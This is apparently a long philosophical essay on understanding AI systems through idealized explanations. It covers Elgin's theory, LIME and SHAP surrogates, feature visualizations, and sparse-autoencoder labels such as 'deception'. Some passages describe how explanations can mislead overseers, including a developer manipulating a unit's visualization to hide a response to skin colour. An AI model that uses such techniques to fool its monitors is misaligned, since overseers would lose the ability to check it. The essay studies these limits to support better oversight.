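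Nawar answers that a chemist can hold the true belief that the size of molecules is irrelevant under certain conditions. Anyone who states Snell's law with its restriction can add that it is a good rule of thumb elsewhere. Nawar also argues that what a sentence suggests to an audience doesn't affect what a thinker grasps. In her 2022 paper, Elgin partly replies to this last point by arguing that Grice's principle helps people communicate because leaving out irrelevant matter helps them think. Nawar adds that even if some useful falsehoods have no true substitute, people who put truth first can accept them without believing them. Elgin relies on the same distinction between acceptance and conviction.

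Reviewing *True Enough* in *Mind*, Bengson (2020) concludes that Elgin's main argument fails. Bengson thinks that her view, rather than the factive one, mishandles what false claims contribute to science, and that it makes a range of simple comparisons of understanding impossible. The second objection would matter to a bank choosing between two explanations of its network. Elgin could compare them for breadth, depth and closeness to the facts, but it is not obvious how she would combine the results.

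Much of this dispute is about whether a false formula is part of a person's understanding or only helps to produce it. Nawar's best point is that a chemist who learns that PV = nRT is only approximate understands gases better than one who thinks it exactly true. Elgin can accept this, since she holds that people who use a model correctly know what it assumes and which inferences it supports. Whoever is right about factivity, an overseer who relies on a surrogate needs some true beliefs about where it goes wrong.

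### How LIME builds a surrogate

Suppose a bank wants to know why its network refused an application. As Fleisher describes the procedure, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary in one, different debts in another, and so on. It runs each copy through the network, records the score, and gives the copy a weight w, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. It then fits a linear formula to the scores. With two inputs x and y, the formula is g = c + px + qy, and LIME chooses c, p and q to minimize the sum of w × (network's score − g)² over all the copies. The overseer usually sees p and q as a bar chart of how much each input mattered.

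LIME has exposed real faults. Applied to a classifier that could tell wolves from huskies, it showed that the classifier was responding to the snow in the background.

Such a formula can be accurate near the case it explains and inaccurate farther away. Suppose the network's true score is xy, the product of two inputs, and the case to explain is x = 2 and y = 3, where the score is 6. Near that point, the surrogate is 6 + 3(x − 2) + 2(y − 3). At (2.1, 3.1), it gives 6.5, close to the true score of 6.51. At (4, 6), it gives 18, but the true score is 24.

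The surrogate shows that, near this case, a small increase in x raises the score by about three times that amount, and a small increase in y raises it by about twice that amount. It doesn't show that each input's effect depends on the other input. The true score equals the surrogate's score plus (x − 2)(y − 3), which is 0.01 at the nearby point and 6 at the distant one. If y is zero, changing x has no effect on the score, and if y is negative, raising x lowers the score, but the surrogate gives x a weight of +3 in both cases.

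The formula also doesn't show how far it can be relied on. If the altered copies lie evenly around (2, 3), the leftover term is positive as often as negative and cancels out of the fit. LIME then produces roughly the same formula whether the copies are close together or far apart. Suppose x and y vary independently and every copy counts equally. If each input has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the scores, but if the standard deviation is 3, it accounts for only about 59%. An overseer can't tell these two cases apart from the bar chart alone, though seeing the percentage would give some warning.

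Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, prefers surrogates that cover a whole network, such as short decision trees, partly because local explanations like LIME's can change greatly after a trivial change to the input. But Páez warns that a linear surrogate of the whole network may miss inputs that matter only in combination. In an extreme case, the network's score is the product of two inputs, x and y. If x and y vary independently and evenly around zero, neither correlates with the score, and the best linear formula is zero. An overseer would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the score. A decision tree that splits on x and then on y would do better, though small changes in the training data can alter the whole tree.

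### The rationalization objection

Some critics think surrogates are the wrong kind of thing to provide understanding at all. Cynthia Rudin, who would rather have banks use simple models in the first place, argued in 2019 that explanations of this sort must be wrong. In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about health care, called what people get from them "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the network better. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and puts it in what he considers its strongest form:

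1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the network.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different result from the network.
3. An explanation that has both these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The argument's conclusion is that surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher grants the first two premises. LIME's formula is linear and a deep network is not, and if a simple model matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. He rejects the third because idealized models in science provide understanding even though they are partly false. The ideal gas law misdescribes how molecules behave and sometimes gives the wrong pressure, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before.

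Fleisher then argues that LIME's inaccuracies bring the same benefits as those of scientific models. LIME's formula is simple enough that people could work it out with pen and paper. LIME also flags inputs that make no difference by setting their influence to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. Finally, it isolates one causal pattern among many. Fleisher compares this to an example from Potochnik, a model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, which represents the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how traits spread, so biologists left them out to isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours. Similarly, LIME leaves out the effects of large changes to an input in order to show the effects of small ones, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

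Fleisher admits that it is trivial to make a model both simple and false. He therefore treats these three benefits only as evidence that an idealization is useful, and expects the model to predict well too.

The comparison with physics is weakest on flagging. Fleisher explains that flagging works because a competent user sees at once that the value is impossible. Anyone with some knowledge of physics knows that molecules attract one another, so they understand that the zero means only that the attraction is negligible here. But a zero next to "postcode" in a report on a loan looks possible. It is what the bank hopes to find, and an overseer could easily take it to mean that the network never uses postcodes.

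A surrogate for the product xy can mislead in this way. At the point (2, 0), the surrogate is 2y, which gives x a weight of zero. Changing x alone has no effect there, but x determines how much y matters. At (5, 1), the true score is 5, while the surrogate gives 2.

LIME's focus on small changes may suit an applicant deciding whether to pay off a credit card. It suits a regulator less well, because the regulator has to consider applicants who differ in many ways at once. Fleisher defends this focus by appealing to the interests of developers, users and applicants together, but these are not always the same.

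### When users do not know where a surrogate fails

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME aim at idealization of Strevens's kind, not that they achieve it. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute's researchers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption did not last. Physicists and the Dutch researchers both used a deliberate falsehood to make calculation easier. But people wanted to use the nitrogen model to work out who was responsible, and how far the nitrogen spreads makes a difference to that.

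Sullivan credits much of the gas law's success to its audience, who generally know enough physics to recognize its idealizations. People who receive explanations of AI systems often know little about machine learning, so she wants researchers to test the explanations directly. One test is whether the surrogate and the network give the same output for every input. LIME fails this test, since in a 2019 comparison Sullivan cites, the best method approached 85% agreement with the network and LIME often did worse.

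Another of her tests is whether the network's decision in a single case stays the same when someone removes the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this, but researchers had produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important input. Passing this test is not enough either. In the example of the product xy, the surrogate at (2, 0) passes because the score there stays at zero whatever x is, but the surrogate is wrong when x and y both change. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may need to pass both tests.

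Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, compares a case with a baseline and averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could change. Take the score xy again, with a baseline of x = 1 and y = 1. Moving to (2, 3) raises the score from 1 to 6. Changing x adds 1 if x changes first and 3 if it changes last, so x gets a SHAP value of 2. Changing y adds 2 if y changes first and 4 if it changes last, so y gets a value of 3. SHAP therefore ranks y above x, whereas LIME ranks x higher, with weights of 3 for x and 2 for y.

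Neither result is wrong, because the two methods measure different things. LIME measures how fast the score changes near the case, while SHAP divides up the difference between the case's score and that of a chosen baseline. But an overseer who reads a list headed "most important factors" may not know which of these it shows. Fleisher (2022) conceded that explanation methods often seem to disagree and that many of their explanations may not yet be well supported. *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Fleisher 2023) calls disagreement one of the biggest problems these methods face.

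A simplified model can also do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on controlled tasks that included balanced brackets and code completion. They then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by reducing the number of dimensions or sorting the states into clusters. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on inputs that differed from it systematically. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, but sometimes the simplified version did better.

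If the simplified version fails where the network succeeds, an overseer who relies on the simplification will underrate the network and may restrict it needlessly. A simplified version that does better than the network is more dangerous, because the overseer may think the network has learned a general rule and approve it for cases it cannot handle. The same worry applies to the replacement models that researchers now build for language models.

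The analogy with the gas law helps the overseer least here. Physicists know that the law becomes unreliable at high pressures and low temperatures, and they can use molecular theory to explain why. Overseers have no comparable theory of where a surrogate will diverge from its network, so they can tell a useful idealization from an error only by checking the surrogate against the network on the kinds of case they care about.

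Such checks are better at showing that a method is bad than that it is good. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) reports that LIME and two other methods gave several effects the wrong sign, as the surrogate for xy does when y is negative. It concludes that a method that fails the evaluation should not reach users, even if they trust it, but that passing does not prove that a method is faithful for every model.

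The usual measures of explanation quality may also mislead developers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight definitions of the Shapley values that SHAP uses and found, drawing on expert reviews, that common metrics did not match human decision-making outcomes. A bank that chose explanations by such metrics might get ones that improve nobody's decisions and encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output uncritically. This could happen without anyone intending it, since Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities can cause explanations to conceal critical limitations.

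### Evidence that links a model to its target

A simple explanation still needs evidence. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main limit on the understanding people get from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain, which she calls link uncertainty. She argues that complexity and opacity matter less.

Sullivan's example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which he ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. He moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind, and repeated this until no coin needed moving. The coins ended up segregated. Anyone can follow the rules, but by themselves they show only how a neighbourhood could become segregated. Many years passed before researchers found some evidence that preferences like those in the model affect where people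 live. Until then, Sullivan argues, the model could not explain why any real neighbourhood was segregated.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on earlier doctors' decisions to order tests, and so explains less about why people become ill.

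The link is weakest for a network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its makers thought it supported a theory about exposure to hormones before birth. Sullivan disagrees because many of the features the network picks up are cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

In these cases Sullivan asks what people can learn about the world through an opaque network. Overseers also need to understand the network itself, and she accepts that opacity can prevent that. But her argument also applies to surrogates, because a surrogate is a model of the network. A linear formula with five terms is as easy to follow as Schelling's checkerboard. Without evidence that the network behaves as the formula does, the formula shows only how a network could have reached the decision.

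People who can run a network can collect evidence about it much more easily than they could about segregation. Suppose the bank has a surrogate meant to cover all its applicants. It could draw 300 past applications at random, run them through both models and count the disagreements. If there were none, the bank could be about 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of applications like those it sampled. Matching results would not show that the surrogate has the reasons right, so the bank would also have to change debts, income and postcode in the sample and see whether both models respond alike. If the sample included no self-employed applicants, the bank would still have no reason to rely on the surrogate for them.

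## How an example or image shows what a network responds to

Overseers of image classifiers often receive pictures instead of formulas. They can't use a picture to make predictions until they decide which of its features matter. Elgin's theory of exemplification is largely about how people make that decision. In this theory, a feature is any property of a thing, such as its colour.

### What a paint card does

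Exemplification is the relation between an example and what it is an example of. Each patch on a paint company's card has a colour and also refers to that colour, so a customer can look at the patch and see what the paint is like. Elgin took the theory from Nelson Goodman, who in 1968 listed exemplification among the signs that something is functioning as a work of art. *Making Manifest* (Elgin, 2011) argues that exemplification matters just as much in science.

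An example must have the feature it exemplifies, a requirement that Elgin calls instantiation. A swatch of herringbone tweed can exemplify herringbone tweed, but a swatch of seersucker can't. A name doesn't have to meet this requirement. Someone can make a pencil stand for a robin just by announcing that it does, but the pencil can exemplify the red of a robin's breast only if it is that red.

An example must refer to the feature as well as have it. A red front door may match the patch on the card exactly, but it becomes an example of that red only when somebody uses it to show a painter which red they want. Elgin points out in *Exemplification* that people can use almost anything as an example. A naturalist can point to a plant in a field as an example of goldenrod, of a native species, or of something that makes people sneeze.

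An example that refers to one of its features also refers indirectly to everything else that has that feature, and Elgin says it typifies that class of things. It can be hard to tell which class an example typifies. When an inspector takes a sample of air from a mineshaft, the sample may be typical of the air in the whole mine or only of the air at one depth. Nobody can tell which by studying the sample, because it depends on how the inspector took it. Likewise, nine photographs that a network classifies as robins may be typical of all the images it classifies that way or only of those it classifies with the highest confidence, so an overseer needs to know how the photographs were chosen.

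Exemplification is also selective. The tailor's swatch is square and frayed at the edges, but it doesn't exemplify those features to customers. The exemplified feature need not be the most noticeable one. A deafening factory process may exemplify to a safety inspector a barely detectable weakness that a saboteur could use. People sometimes hide distracting features, as orchestras do when they audition players behind a curtain so that the judges attend to the music and not to the player's race or gender.

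Elgin divides the features of an example into exemplified, scaffolding and inert ones. In a field guide's drawing of a robin, the red breast is exemplified. A small arrow pointing to the breast is scaffolding, which helps the reader find the exemplified feature. The typeface of the caption is inert. Readers of field guides know these distinctions, so they don't mistake the arrow for part of the bird.

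Scientists rely on conventions about which features of an example count. Elgin borrows Goodman's comparison of an electrocardiogram with a Hokusai drawing that happens to contain the same line. Cardiologists agree in advance that only the shape and frequency of the wave count, and only to a certain precision. In the drawing, the thickness of the line or even the weave of the paper may matter. Elgin thinks an experiment is probably flawed if scientists never agree on what it exemplifies, though a piece of music isn't flawed just because critics never agree on what it exemplifies. Many pictures used to explain networks are more like the Hokusai, because no convention settles whether their colour, texture, shape or position counts.

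Pictures do have one advantage over labels, because they can exemplify features that have no name, much as a physical therapist can demonstrate a movement that is too subtle to describe. Networks sometimes respond to such features. For example, researchers have found units that react when fine detail on one side of an image gives way to coarse detail on the other. Most people can recognise this pattern once they have seen it but would never think to name it.

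### Models as examples

A scientific model can exemplify features too. Elgin develops an account by the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes in which models work by denotation, demonstration and interpretation. The Newlyn–Phillips machine, for instance, denotes, or stands for, an economy, and the water flowing through it represents money. In the demonstration, an economist changes the flow and watches what the water does. In the interpretation, the economist concludes that money would behave in the corresponding way.

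To interpret a diagram or model, people need to know which of its features also belong to the thing it represents. Diagrams of Kepler's first law usually show the earth's orbit as a long oval, although the orbit's longest and shortest diameters differ by only about 0.014%. Such a diagram exemplifies only that the orbit is an ellipse, so a student who takes it to exemplify the orbit's exact shape will be badly wrong. Elgin adds that a good model keeps people from drawing useless conclusions, such as that a container of gas is not a giraffe, which follows from the gas law.

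An overseer uses a surrogate formula in the same way, lowering an applicant's debts in the formula and expecting the network's score to change about as much as the formula's. The formula exemplifies a relation between debts and score, and the overseer learns about the network only if the network shares that relation.

With pictures, it is easier to mistake which things share a feature. A picture of a red breast shares its red with other images that the network puts in the same class, but it has very little in common with the network, which contains nothing red. The picture therefore gives the overseer access to that class of images, and any conclusion about the network's inner workings is a further inference.

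### The photograph and the field guide

Sara Mann applied this theory to image classifiers to find out which kinds of picture help people understand why a network puts images in a class such as "robin". The class is the set of images the network labels "robin", including any it labels wrongly. Mann thinks people who understand the class should be able to judge whether the network would put a new image in it.

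She imagines someone who doesn't know what a certain bird looks like and consults a photograph. It shows an odd specimen surrounded by several other unfamiliar birds. The person then finds a field guide's drawing of a typical bird, which emphasises its distinctive marks and leaves out the rest. Mann calls an ambiguous example like the photograph a sample. She calls an example like the drawing, which somebody has designed or chosen so that people are unlikely to misread it, an exemplar. (Elgin uses "exemplar" for anything that exemplifies.) The difference between samples and exemplars is one of degree, and a well-chosen photograph can be an exemplar.

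An exemplar should also have a clear scope. If developers trained a skin-cancer classifier mostly on pictures of light skin, doctors need to know that a typical "melanoma" image may not show how the classifier treats darker skin.

Mann finds most existing explanations closer to the cluttered photograph. Some methods pick prototypes, which are real images typical of a class, and may add a few images that the prototypes represent badly. Others collect the images that activate a unit most strongly. Viewers usually know which class these images are meant to typify, but they get little help working out which features the images exemplify. Shown a set of robins, people will assume the network is responding to the bird, when it may be responding to a watermark or the background.

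Heat maps give more help because their colours direct attention to part of the image. The colours need a key, since red represents strong influence by convention and isn't an example of it. Mann's main objection is that a heat map shows which area influenced the network but not which feature of that area did. If the robin's breast is highlighted, the network may have responded to its colour, its roundness or the texture of its feathers. A heat map cannot show the influence of a property of the whole image, such as brightness or contrast. It also explains the classification of only one image, so it gives people little basis for judging others.

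She prefers feature visualization, which generates an artificial image. The program usually starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen unit's activation, changes the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats this many times. It searches for the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ is the weight given to the penalty.

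If an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, then without a penalty the program will make the first pixel as bright as possible and the second as dark as possible. Mann expects images made in this way to contain few inert features, because adding a branch or a patch of sky doesn't raise the unit's output unless the unit responds to it. With a weak penalty, however, the images tend to be surreal, with several distorted fragments of birds in one picture. A strong penalty makes them look more natural but brings back features that merely tend to accompany the important ones. Mann still concludes that these images come closest to exemplars when people want to understand a whole class.

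The two-pixel example also shows a limit of this approach. A unit that computes 2x₁ − 0.01x₂ has exactly the same best image as the other unit, although the second pixel barely affects its output. An overseer who saw only the best image would think that both units responded equally strongly to a dark second pixel.

### Whether anyone can make a good exemplar

One of the three objections Mann considers to her proposal is that networks rely on features too alien for people to grasp. For example, researchers can alter an image so slightly that people notice no difference, yet the network gives it a completely different label. Mann replies that people and networks may not be so different. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of labels for images like these, people could often tell which one the network had given. Other researchers have found units that respond to familiar things such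 as snow, houses and ovens. Mann adds that if the features are unintelligible, probably no other kind of explanation would work either. Her reply is reasonable, but a short list makes the task easier, because people can rule out the other labels without understanding why the network gave the label it did.

Another objection draws on the philosopher Cameron Buckner's argument that networks form abstract representations of a class that leave out size, pose and position, whereas any drawing of a bird has to show it in some pose. Mann answers that ornithologists successfully use drawings of birds in particular poses because their readers know to ignore the pose. She seems right, and a second drawing in a different pose would help any reader who didn't know that.

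The most serious objection is that making an exemplar requires the understanding it is supposed to provide. An artist who draws a robin for a field guide already knows which marks distinguish robins from other birds. Nobody can know what to emphasise in a picture of a network's "robin" class without knowing which features the network uses.

Mann replies that examples can produce new understanding as well as pass it on. A team led by Nick Cammarata studied the roughly 10,000 units of one network partly by generating an image for each, without knowing what the images would show. Elgin makes the same point with the mine inspector, who takes a sample of air to find out which gases are in it.

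This reply shows that people can make an informative picture before they understand the network. It is less clear that they can make an exemplar in Mann's sense. The mine inspector has instruments that measure each gas separately and an established sampling procedure. Feature visualization guarantees only that a unit responds strongly to the whole image, so the viewer has to work out which parts cause the response. Someone also has to choose the penalty that makes the image look natural, and may choose it because the results look like things people recognise. To learn whether the picture emphasises the right features, researchers have to check it against other images.

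### Predicting what a unit responds to

If synthetic images are better examples than photographs, they should help people predict more accurately how a network will respond to new images. Several experiments have tested this for individual channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment using the network Inception V1. Participants saw reference images for one channel, some of which excited it strongly and others hardly at all. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that would excite it more. To make the choice as easy as possible, the experimenters took one photograph from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

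In the main experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, while guessing would have given 50%. They were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster with photographs. In another experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% of the time with photographs. Experts on neural networks did no better than anyone else. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images for channels whose synthetic images earlier researchers had selected as especially easy to interpret.

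The new images were always photographs, which may have given photographic references an advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural images. The same is true of overseers, such as a radiologist who has to judge how a classifier will treat the next scan rather than an artificial image.

Synthetic images might still be better at separating features that usually occur together. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, so it can be hard to tell from them which of the two a unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the same network. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would excite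 the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, and those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs were right 66% or 67% of the time. The differences among the groups with reference images were too small to show that any one kind was better. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants. Simple rules that ignored the reference images, such as choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, were right up to 63% of the time.

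Blurring everything in the photographs except the part that mattered most to the channel made no noticeable difference. This result is especially awkward for Mann, who recommends just this kind of help in finding the exemplified feature. The task may have been too coarse to reveal a benefit, because the squares all had the same size and shape and could not cover an eye precisely. But people who saw the same kind of reference images also agreed only moderately in their choices, so the images had not made clear to them what the channel responded to.

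Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task with nine networks and more than 1,900 people, and people did better with photographs than with synthetic images for every network. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing new, slightly less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply with photographic references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The drop matters for breadth of understanding because most images a deployed network receives are not at the extremes of any unit's range.

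Even the better scores probably overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reran the task for two of the networks, but replaced the reference images that strongly excited a unit with ones from the middle of its response range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People still did better than guessing, with 60.0% correct for one network and 53.6% for the other. They could see the images that hardly excited the unit, and so could reject whichever new photograph looked more like those. Someone who knows only that a unit does not respond to corn can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what it does respond to.

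This shortcut cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs. In one version of the earlier experiment, participants saw one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones. They were right 73% of the time when the image was a photograph and about 65% of the time when it was synthetic.

None of these experiments tests Mann's ranking exactly, because she is concerned with whole classes, such as all the images a network calls robins, and the experiments tested channels inside a network. But she prefers synthetic images because they contain fewer inert features, and that reason applies to channels as well. On the available evidence, having fewer inert features doesn't make synthetic images more useful to the people who look at them.

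Mann may have underestimated how well a set of photographs can show which features matter. Suppose a unit responds to red breasts, and 30% of the photographs with red breasts have an irrelevant green background. A single photograph has a 30% chance of including that background, but the chance that nine photographs picked at random all include it is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. The viewer can therefore disregard features that vary among the photographs, which the field guide's artist would have left out.

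Example pictures work badly for features that nearly always occur together. If 90% of a network's husky pictures have snow in them, the chance that all nine examples do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The viewer could not then tell whether the dog or the snow mattered. The best remedy is to add pictures that contain only one of the two, such as a husky on grass and a snowfield with no dog, and to record how the network responds to each.

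### Pictures that do not depend on the network

A picture can be clear and easy to interpret but have little to do with the network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explains the network's decisions should change completely, but the heat maps from some methods barely changed.

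This simple test catches an error that people can easily miss. A method that mostly traces the outlines of objects will produce a convincing picture for nearly any network, because people expect a classifier to look at the object. A doctor who sees the edge of a tumour highlighted may feel reassured, even though the method would highlight the same edge if the network had learned nothing. In Elgin's terms, such a map is not tethered to the network. Before relying on a method, an auditor can ask the supplier to run this test, though a method that passes may still be wrong in other ways.

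Feature visualizations can fail in a different way. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's visualization can be made to show something unrelated to what the unit normally responds to, while its responses to ordinary images stay the same. This is possible because a visualization records only the unit's behavior at one extreme, on tuned noise unlike any image the network processes in use. The unit's responses to ordinary images, such as photographs of birds, don't determine its response to that noise.

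The possibility of deliberate manipulation matters most to an overseer. A developer who wanted to hide that a unit responds to skin colour could, at least in principle, make its visualization show something harmless. Photographs are harder to fake in this way if auditors choose them and run the network themselves, because they can then see the unit's actual responses. But a developer who supplies the photographs can leave out any that would reveal the response to skin colour.

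### Newer visualizations and newer tests

Synthetic images have improved since these experiments. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of a newer method, MACO, in which 174 people used visualizations to predict which of two images would excite a unit more. Their accuracy depended on the kind of visualization and the network it came from. *VITAL* (2025) presents another method and a study in which 58 people matched the method's images to words, compared them with photographs that excited the same unit, and described them in their own words. The images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

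Some of these tasks are closer to oversight than others. As *VITAL* acknowledges, a person who already knows that an image is meant to show a "robin" will easily see one in it. Describing an image with no hint is a better test, but a description that fits the image may still describe the unit poorly. Both studies suggest that people can do more with the newer synthetic images than with the older ones, but neither shows whether the newer images would now work better than a set of nine photographs.

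The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues gave participants no options to choose between, so they could not answer by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and a heat map for each photograph, all for one pattern of activity inside a network. Some then clicked where they expected the pattern to be active in a new photograph, and others described the pattern in words. The researchers tested six networks and analysed the answers of 377 people.

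They scored each click against a heat map of the new photograph. A click scores 1 on the most active point, 0 on the least active, and 0.5 on a point of average activity. If the average lies at the 80th percentile, for example, a click at the 90th percentile is halfway from the average to the top and scores 0.75. Random clicks would then average only 0.35, so 0.5 isn't quite the score for blind guessing. Random clicks would average 0.5 for a pattern spread evenly over the image, with the average at the 50th percentile.

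Typical scores ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2 to 0.86 for an older kind of network trained on labelled images. All four of the newer, general-purpose networks scored lower than the older network of similar size. People did better with networks whose patterns were active in small, well-defined areas. The scoring method can't explain this, because it gives higher scores to patterns that spread over the whole image. With only six networks, though, some other difference among them could be responsible.

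Since everyone saw all three kinds of picture together, the study cannot show which kind helped. Its scores also depend on heat maps, so it partly tests whether people can predict what a heat map will look like. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, the networks ranked in broadly the same order, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one method.

The study's participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions on a five-point scale. Average confidence varied little between networks, from 3.38 to 3.68, but it was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement among people's descriptions of its patterns. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether its radiologists understood such pictures by asking whether they found them clear. It would learn more by asking them to mark where the network would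 respond on scans they had not seen before.

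## Whether labels on internal features tell an overseer what a model represents

In those experiments, people had to work out what a set of pictures had in common. A label such as "deception" saves an overseer that work. Most such labels belong to features of language models. An overseer who sees that a feature labelled "deception" is active may conclude that the model is representing deception. How safe that conclusion is depends on how researchers found and named the feature.

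### From units to features

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that a network has a limited number of units, so some of them have to serve several features. This complicates the simpler approach of labelling every unit. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, or mix of active units, and there can be more directions than units.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and three features. Legal language produces the activity (1, 0), French produces (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery produces (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit's activity is −0.5 for both French and cookery, so someone who watches only that unit can't tell them apart. Watching both units is enough to distinguish all three features, as long as only one is active at a time.

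A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of features. One part of it turns the activity x into a list of strengths, z₁ to zₘ, one for each feature. The other part multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, d, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

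over a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how much it counts.

The penalty matters because many combinations of features can give the same reconstruction. In the example, French at strength 1 reproduces (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. French at strength 2 combined with legal language and cookery at strength 1 each gives the same result, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. The penalty favours the first description because its strengths add up to 1 instead of 4.

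Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote a layer of 2,304 numbers in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B as 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. The training objective does not reward features for being understandable to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Somebody still has to find out what each feature responds to.

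### How a feature gets its label

Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record how strongly a feature responds to each token, which is a word or part of a word. They then ask a person or another language model what the texts that produced the strongest responses have in common, and use the answer as the feature's label.

In Elgin's terms, the texts that activate a feature most strongly are examples, and the label identifies which of their properties they exemplify. Twenty texts about deception might also all be in English, come from novels and contain quotation marks. An overseer who relies on the label "deception" will disregard those properties and expect deception wherever the feature is active.

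To score a label, researchers give it to a model that has not seen the feature's activity and ask it to predict that activity on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In detection, the model only picks out the texts in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation.

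Newer procedures use more than the texts that activate a feature most strongly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model sees up to ten of those texts and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. A different model then tests the label on up to 50 texts in which the feature is active and 50 random texts in which it isn't. In a harder version of the test, the texts in which the feature is inactive are ones that activate a similar feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates labels from the feature's internal representation. Its instructions for judging labels also include a warning against vague ones, such as "things" or "important words".

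### What a "deception" label supports

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, and the 20 texts that activate it most strongly all concern deception. A labelling model names it "deception". Someone then checks all million tokens by hand and finds 1,500 that concern deception. The feature was active on 300 of them.

| | Concerns deception | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
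| Feature is silent | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The feature's precision, the share of its firings that fit the label, is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Its recall, the share of tokens about deception on which it fires, is 300 out of 1,500, or 20%. An overseer couldn't have worked out either figure from the 20 strongest texts. If someone had picked 20 firings at random, the chance that all of them concerned deception would have been 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion.

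The label supports some inferences. If the feature fires as strongly on a new text as it did on those 20, the text probably concerns deception. A firing of any strength raises the probability from 0.15% to 30%. An auditor who reads the 1,000 flagged tokens in context will find 300 cases, while one who reads 1,000 random tokens should expect to find one or two.

But an overseer learns very little when the feature does not fire. The feature misses 80% of the cases, so the probability that a token concerns deception falls only from 0.15% to 0.12% when it does not fire. This is not enough evidence for an overseer to clear a model's answer.

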